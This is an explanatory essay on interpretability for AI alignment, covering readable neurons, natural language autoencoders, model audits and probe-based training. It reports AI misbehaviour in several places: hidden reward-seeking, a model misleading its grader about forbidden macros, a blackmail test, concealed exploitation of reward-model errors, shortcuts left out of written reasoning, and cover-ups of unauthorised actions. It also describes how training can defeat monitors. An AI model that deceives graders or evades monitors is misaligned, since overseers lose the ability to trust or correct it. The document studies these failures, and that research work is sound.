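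In one toy experiment, anyone who read only the model's words would have missed the reason for its answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depends on small details of the prompt and apparently doesn't replicate on the public version of the model.

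Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to write out the steps, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be. Neither finding means that the models are hiding anything.

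### The case that neurons are already readable

Researchers could avoid this problem if they knew how to read the activations directly. For years most believed that individual neurons were the wrong place to look because, as Anthropic once explained, each neuron helps to represent many concepts. They relied on sparse autoencoders instead, and accepted that any error in the autoencoder would carry over into their reading.

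In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was unnecessary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products, and helped find some of the evidence the essay rejects.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, made sense, and one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain both observations. Cammarata instead blames ordinary faults in the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. When the network used improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data.

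The two explanations predict different things for small networks. If superposition is right, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a broader category, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

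Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination. According to Cammarata, nothing in the network does so, and nobody seems to have published a circuit in which this happens.

The essay attributes most neurons that still look confused to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

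Neurons in current language models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive outputs, so each neuron has two "poles" that may mean different things. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the gap doesn't measure how much clearer networks have become.

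A companion study offers firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three ways:

- **How many activations matter.** Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main layers. The model's loss at predicting text rose by only 2.9%.
- **How many jobs a neuron has.** They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than any others.
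- **Whether a short description predicts the neuron.** AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and described it in words. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, the predictions could replace the real ones and undo 73% of the damage done by removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.

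The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test, because a description that only summarised known examples would probably not lead to texts with stronger activations.

### From readable neurons to a readable aim

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would add a lot because Goodfire's researchers built the tools, ran the audits and set the thresholds.

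"One job" has no fixed meaning, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Recursive generalization makes the judgement harder. Each step looks reasonable to someone who has watched a neuron's response expand from "iy" to "do it yourself", and a sympathetic observer might be able to connect almost any two patterns through such steps.

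The test behind the 95% accuracy was also easy, because it used random text for comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a model given only the description "this neuron is about Colorado" will do well. A monitor would need to distinguish similar cases, such as a model planning a deception and a model writing a story about one.

The evidence supports the claim that when a neuron in a large modern model fires strongly, people can usually work out why. This is a large change from the view that neurons are hopeless to interpret, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons in their model are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.

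For alignment, the rare exceptions may matter most. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 3% are unexplained, 60,000 remain. Tigges and colleagues describe one neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but, rarely, to tornadoes. An average over ordinary text hardly reflects that second response, and would hardly reflect a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

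Inferring a model's aims from its neurons is a bigger step. Suppose a model's active neurons stand for "engineer", "test" and "avoid mentioning". Each neuron is readable, but together they could be part of a plan to deceive the engineer or a summary of an office policy. To tell which, researchers would have to work out how the neurons combine over many layers and tokens. Readable neurons would make this easier, but nobody has yet inferred a model's aims from its neurons.

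### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders skip the neurons and try to describe a whole set of activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start with three copies of the same language model. One is the target, which they leave unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, learns to turn activations into text, and the third, the reconstructor, learns to turn the text back into activations. Training works like this:

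1. The researchers run a text through the target and copy its activations h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a few short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor receives only those passages and outputs its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The training program measures the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the reconstructor to shrink this distance, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that keep it small.

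The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation in the activations doesn't survive the trip through words.

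This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true. If the verbaliser wrote "mouse" for every rabbit and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap, the score would be just as good. Reconstruction has the same problem in neurosymbolic models.

Two parts of the training tie the words to their usual meanings. Before the main training, both copies train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. During the main training, a penalty discourages large changes in how the verbaliser writes. In some early experiments without the initial training, the descriptions became garbled even though reconstruction improved.

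The researchers checked for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, gave them a steering vector, and they changed the model's activations to

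h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The word "mouse" was also in the edited description, so the vector might simply have made that word more likely.

The odd-number experiment rules out that explanation. Its descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They had not added the word "odd" or any number, so the description seems to have captured something about why the model chose its numbers. This is the kind of evidence the argument about aims requires, although it concerns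 a very small aim in a setting built to reveal it.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has harmful aims or habits, usually before its release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6, and they were most useful for suggesting explanations that people could check by other means.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language questions in the training data into English but forgotten to translate the answers, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

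Another case shows how much can depend on interpretation. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because these references didn't appear earlier, the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which internal features affect an output showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and relied on that more than on the tool's result.

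A training record from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows behavior that is harder to excuse. The task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a variable to indicate that it had not. Descriptions of the model's internals characterized the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but nothing in the model's written output did so.

The most systematic result concerns whether models recognize that they are being tested. In one simulation, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the testers see whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer or mention being tested, but one description of its internals included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens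 from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as test-aware if a grading model found awareness of being tested in any description.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never said in those runs that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had made available for training. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion.

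Nobody can directly verify whether the model recognised the tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the test prompts to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried.

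These checks support comparisons between tests better than they support any single percentage. Each response has 50 descriptions, so one false alarm per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of responses. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, but those conversations may also contain less that looks like a test.

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail simulation, it flagged this awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Random sampling explains part of the gap, because the model's remark about being tested takes up only a few tokens of a long response. But the descriptions at neighbouring tokens didn't mention the awareness either.

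### When the descriptions are made up

The verbaliser's descriptions also include made-up details. One description for the couplet about the carrot quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Another, for a text on Korean history, named a historical record that the text doesn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a second model check such claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. False claims were usually still related to the subject. They were about as frequent late in training as early on, so longer training may not get rid of them.

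All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", where there is no known answer to compare against. The rules of thumb may also work for such claims, but nobody has shown that they do.

The verbaliser could also make a wrong claim about the model's reasoning because it is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions from the activations. If the activations indicate a simulated office, a blackmail opportunity and an AI system, the verbaliser might infer that this looks like a test even if the target model never did. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are less able to add such inferences because they only apply simple operations to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend treating the descriptions as a source of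 hypotheses to confirm by other methods.

### A hidden motive that researchers planted

To test whether a method detects harmful aims, researchers need a model whose aims they know, which they can get by training one deliberately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had first trained it on made-up documents about a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 errors that reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

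An AI agent then investigated the model. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these errors and was exploiting them, which is harder than noticing a single habit. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents with other interpretability tools instead succeeded less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

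The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the made-up documents, so it was not repeating its own training data. But both of its halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so they already contained what that model had learned. Starting from copies is reasonable because a company auditing its own model could do the same.

The choice of layer is more of a problem. The researchers read the activations just before the model's midpoint because earlier work on the same model found a feature for reward-model errors there. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know beforehand which layer to read.

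The agents also knew there was something to find, since they had been told to identify the cause of the model's misalignment. When they could search the made-up documents directly, a simple search for "reward model" worked so well that the autoencoder provided no benefit.

### What a clean audit is worth

Finding a planted motive 15% of the time is useful, because one success gives the developers something specific to check. A failure to find anything tells them much less. Suppose again that one model in ten has a harmful aim. If an audit detects such an aim with probability d and never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the probability of a harmful aim is

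0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

With d = 0.15, this is 8.6%, hardly less than the original 10%. With d = 0.9, it would be 1.1%.

Repeating the audit helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of finding the aim, would all miss it only 4% of the time. But attempts that use the same autoencoder on the same layer will miss whatever it misses. If the aim never appears in the descriptions from that layer, all the attempts will fail.

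The 15% also can't be applied to other models, because it describes one planted motive that connects dozens of odd habits in a relatively small model. An aim that a model acquired by itself might be easier to find, for example because it affects more of what the model does. It might also be harder to find, because no auditor thinks to look for it or because it leaves no trace until a rare situation arises.

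Some of what a model computes may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger share of its processing is automatic. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model might share this limit, though it gets training that the model never had.

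Coverage is narrower still because the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token and layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a record longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the records in a real audit are often longer. Someone therefore has to choose which passages to read, and will naturally pick the ones that already look suspicious.

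Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he doesn't see a realistic way to understand enough of the complexity to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Nanda still sees value in the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. That would be excellent coverage for everyday behaviour. Whether it would catch a deceptive model depends on which concepts it misses, and a deceptive plan could easily be among the hardest things to read.

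The case for using interpretability to discover misalignment is much stronger than the case for using it to certify alignment. Finding a harmful aim in a model's internals is strong evidence of a problem if other methods confirm it. How much reassurance to take from finding nothing depends on the method's record at finding problems of that kind, and so far that record consists mostly of problems that researchers put there themselves.

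### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems and find a measurable task on current models that stands in for it. On that task, they try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe.

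One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a few features, but nobody could say how much a given improvement in that score mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected interpretable classifiers to be more robust, so that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would generalize better to new kinds of input. This was largely false, which is direct evidence against one of the hopes that drew people to interpretability.

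Sparse autoencoders helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, including a goal planted in a model. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, collecting examples of it usually worked better. The best way to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Despite years of work on them, autoencoders did no better.

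Models have become more interesting to study because they now show behaviour that matters for safety, such as cheating on tasks and recognising tests. They have also become harder to reverse-engineer. Much of this behaviour arises over long chains of reasoning and many uses of outside tools, which methods designed to explain a single prediction don't handle well. In addition, when researchers disable one component, others compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component was doing.

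Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in December 2026. Its main goal had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to Lindsey, the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. It focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

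Anthropic's reasons are more urgent than DeepMind's were a year earlier. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If chains of thought are becoming less informative, investigators will have to rely more on activations.

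Both teams could still be giving up too early. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially even if they never solve the whole problem. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thinks the outcome was foreseeable.

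*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks, it has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, and the work that survives may be whatever raised the score rather than what produced understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that delivers neither practical results nor understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. That seems too harsh, given that the method helped find faulty training data. But a description that people can't trace back to the computation is hard to rely on when there is nothing else to check it against.

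Cammarata's results, if they hold up, weaken one of DeepMind's reasons for changing course. Nanda and colleagues list superposition among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering, and readable neurons would largely remove it, though self-repair, long chains of reasoning and tool use would remain. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run the experiments and write the descriptions, so reading a large model neuron by neuron may no longer be too laborious. Nobody has yet tested such a reading with an auditing game like the one used to test the natural language autoencoders, in which the auditor has to find an answer that the game's designers already know.

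## Correcting a model through what is read inside it

An audit that finds a harmful aim in a model is much more useful if people can then remove it. The case for interpretability assumes that people can correct what they find inside a model, and that assumption needs separate evidence. Researchers have tried correcting single answers, changing what a model learns in training, and altering the activations or weights of a trained model.

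### Overwriting a concept by hand

The simplest correction is test-time intervention, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020. A person overwrites wrong concept scores, as in the example of the gull with the half-hidden bill. The correction applies only to that picture, because the part of the network that turns pixels into scores stays the same. It will probably score the next half-hidden bill wrongly too.

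The correction applies to only one picture. The part of the network that turns pixels into scores does not change, so it will probably score the next half-hidden bill wrongly too.

Leakage can turn a correct intervention into a new error. Suppose a bottleneck has only the concept "hooked bill" and has to tell gulls from hawks, which both have hooked bills. Joint training may hide another property, webbed feet, in the exact value of the score. The numbers here are invented:

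| | Score for "hooked bill" | Total, 10 × score − 7.5 | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, as predicted | 0.9 | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| Hawk, as predicted | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Either bird, after a person enters 1 | 1.0 | +2.5 | 0.92 |

Both predicted scores are above 0.5, so the concept is perfectly accurate, and both answers are right. If a user sees the hawk's hooked bill and enters 1, that erases the information about the hawk's feet, and the model then calls the hawk a waterbird.

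Training the two parts of the model independently prevents this. The model then can't tell the two birds apart, but the developers can see from its errors that a concept is missing.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A lasting correction has to change the weights. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a well-known way to do this, called "right for the right reasons". An annotator marks the parts of each training picture that should not matter, such as the water behind a gull. The mask A is 1 for every marked pixel value and 0 elsewhere, and the loss for each picture is

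−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ Σ_d [A_d · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂x_d]²

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and x_d is a pixel value. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second grows when changes to the marked pixels would change the prediction, and λ sets its strength. Without the mask, this would be much like the input-gradient regularisation that researchers use for adversarial robustness.

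One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) later found that an ordinary network classified about 60% of these test images correctly, compared with about 99% for a network trained with the penalty. The method can work very well when someone knows where the misleading cue is.

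The same comparison included digits whose colour predicted the answer in training but was misleading in testing. The penalty made no difference, and accuracy stayed close to zero, because the colour is in the same pixels as the digit and no mask can cover one without the other. Rieger and colleagues' own method, which penalises what single pixels contribute by themselves, reached only about 31%. A mask can be used to train a bird classifier to ignore the lake, but not to use the shape of the bill instead of its colour.

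Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has better reasons for its answers. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined methods that train a model to answer questions about pictures by attending to the regions people consider relevant. These methods raised accuracy, but training models to attend to random, irrelevant regions raised it by a similar amount. The training had mainly stopped the models from relying too much on the wording of the questions.

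A person also has to suspect the cue before they can mask it. Ross and colleagues suggest a partial workaround. They train a network, mask whatever its gradients show it relied on, and train another, which has to fit the data in a different way. A person can then choose among the resulting networks. This helps only if one of them uses the right features and the person can recognise it.

### Steering and editing

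Researchers can change a language model's activations by adding a steering vector to them while the model generates text. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it off at any time.

A simpler alternative to steering is to ask the model to behave differently. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests how well different methods make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Orgad and colleagues cite this result as an example of why interpretability methods need to be compared with simpler ones.

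The benchmark somewhat favours prompting, because "write about bridges" is easy to put into words. An instruction is a poor way to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, and Anthropic's researchers used steering for that. Steering is therefore probably more useful for experimenting on a model than for controlling it day to day.

Model editing changes the weights, usually to replace a fact. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists its strength as precise updates that preserve other knowledge, and its limits as a mainly factual scope and possible side effects. The mathematics shows where side effects can come from. Suppose a layer W turns the activations k for "Eiffel Tower" into an output that leads to "Paris", and an editor wants the output v* instead. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

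W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Now W′k = v*, as intended. But the output for any other input k₂ also changes, by (v* − Wk) times (k·k₂)/(k·k). If k₂ is as long as k and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, its output moves by 30% of the intended change. Practical methods choose the change to better preserve the outputs for other inputs, but they can't fully preserve them when many inputs overlap.

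Knowing where a model stores something may not help to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a standard tracing method to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, and then edited different layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. This is some of the most direct evidence against the assumption that people can correct what they can read in a model. Orgad and colleagues list targeted repair among the field's most practical goals, but say it is not yet fully practical.

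### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have gone on to give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with concept ablation fine-tuning. They looked for directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, the activations h become

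h − (v·h)v

The method removes the direction only during training. It cut harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or reducing performance on the task.

Deleting a concept from a model's activations during training works because strengthening the concept then can't reduce the loss. The model therefore learns the task in some other way.

Correcting what a model learns during training depends on the model having another way to fit the data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model learning mathematics from texts written in pirate talk. If an engineer removes the pirate-talk directions from the gradient, the network finds a new way to represent pirate talk, because training on these texts rewards it at every step. An intervention has to be extremely robust if it blocks the only way to fit the data, but it can be much weaker if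 it only makes an unwanted lesson slightly harder to learn than a wanted one.

### Probes as a training signal

Developers can also use a probe to tell the training program what to discourage. This is attractive for honesty, because a dishonest answer can look just like an honest one to the person grading it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the idea on three language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The simplest probe gives each token a score z(h) = w·h + b, which is positive when the activations look harmful or dishonest. The procedure is:

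1. The researchers fit a probe to activations from labelled responses.
2. The model writes new responses, and the probe scores every token.
3. The training program changes the model to reduce the average of max(0, 1 + z(h)), which reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. Another term discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary requests.
4. The researchers either leave the probe as it was (a frozen probe) or update it to fit the changed model, and return to step 2.

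When the researchers kept the probes frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had changed the activations that the probes read without removing the harmful behaviour. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmfulness fell substantially.

Honesty also improved on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with several that each detected part of the problem. General abilities hardly changed. The original model argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax when prompted to, while the retrained model responded that the claim was false.

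On one model, the researchers compared this training with steering and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Training with probes balanced safety and usefulness better than steering did at every amount of data. It also beat DPO with few examples, but the two were about equal with 5,000 pairs. Internal signals may therefore be most useful when good examples are scarce.

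Lower harmfulness did not always mean better behaviour. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Often they wrote disrupted text or responded as if the request were harmless, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe that penalises bad responses can't specify what a good one would look like. In the honesty experiments, however, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

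Afterwards, the researchers fitted new linear probes to test whether the two properties were still readable. The new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models. This is encouraging, but the probes were tested on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data. The results show that the models still represent harmfulness and dishonesty in labelled responses, but detecting any dishonesty that remains in the models' own answers is harder.

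### Training on outputs can harm probes too

A common worry is that training a model on a probe will make the probe less accurate. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared training on probes with training on the text alone. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, write five replies to each toxic internet comment. They used either a text classifier or probes to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the less toxic one.

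Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The table shows the results. The researchers fitted the held-out probes before training but did not use them in it, and they fitted the retrained probes afterwards.

| What chose the better reply | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
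| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more, but it also made toxicity harder to read from the activations, even though no probe was used in that training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores creates an incentive to preserve the differences that the probes detect.

The results come from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while retrained probes were about as accurate as after ordinary fine-tuning. They think the difference from DPO may be that this loss lets training adjust the activations directly, whereas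 DPO uses the probe only to choose between finished replies.

### When the penalty changes the measure

These experiments bear on the main objection to correcting models this way, that optimizing against a measure of bad reasoning can change the measurement without changing the reasoning. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

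*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

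*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If these features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

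The penalty probably caused this decline, because in a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. But the run was small and was not part of training any production model. The model also still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained informative, though less so than before.

The frozen probes failed in a similar way. The training signal improved, but the behaviour continued. Moving from text to activations therefore doesn't remove the problem by itself. But the updated probes did better, so the effect depends on how developers train against the probes.

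### Goodfire's reply

Goodfire accepts that simple ways of training on a probe fail, but argues that better ones exist. It aims to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. Its main principle is "not fighting backprop", where backprop is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. A method should guide the model towards something else it could learn from the data, instead of trying to block what training keeps reinforcing.

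To do this, engineers have to see what an example would teach. In Goodfire's simple version, a sparse autoencoder gives feature i a direction dᵢ and, at token t, a strength aᵢ(t). The effect of the example on that feature is roughly the average over all tokens of

aᵢ(t) · (dᵢ · ∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. For a text that does arithmetic in pirate talk, the calculation picks out features for mathematics and for pirate talk, but also for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So". A person, or a language model following written principles, could then choose which of these to keep.

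The essay says that algorithms for making this choice exist but doesn't describe one in detail. It acknowledges that present techniques shape fairly simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's features may drift during training, so the labels could become outdated while engineers are using them.

Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model:

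1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Reward probes score the retraction or correction. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, updates the model being trained but not the copy.

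The complete system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making up less in the first place, and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which seems to make the rest of the answer more accurate. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come from saying less.

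Without inserted corrections, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31%. The untrained model did about as well with the probes and inserted corrections. Training therefore contributed less than the headline figure suggests, and most of the benefit depends on running the probes whenever the model answers.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having a larger model check the claims by searching the web would have cost about $344,000. But they first needed the larger model to label the probes' training data, and it also graded the results. Any consistent mistake it made could have affected both the labels and the grades, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

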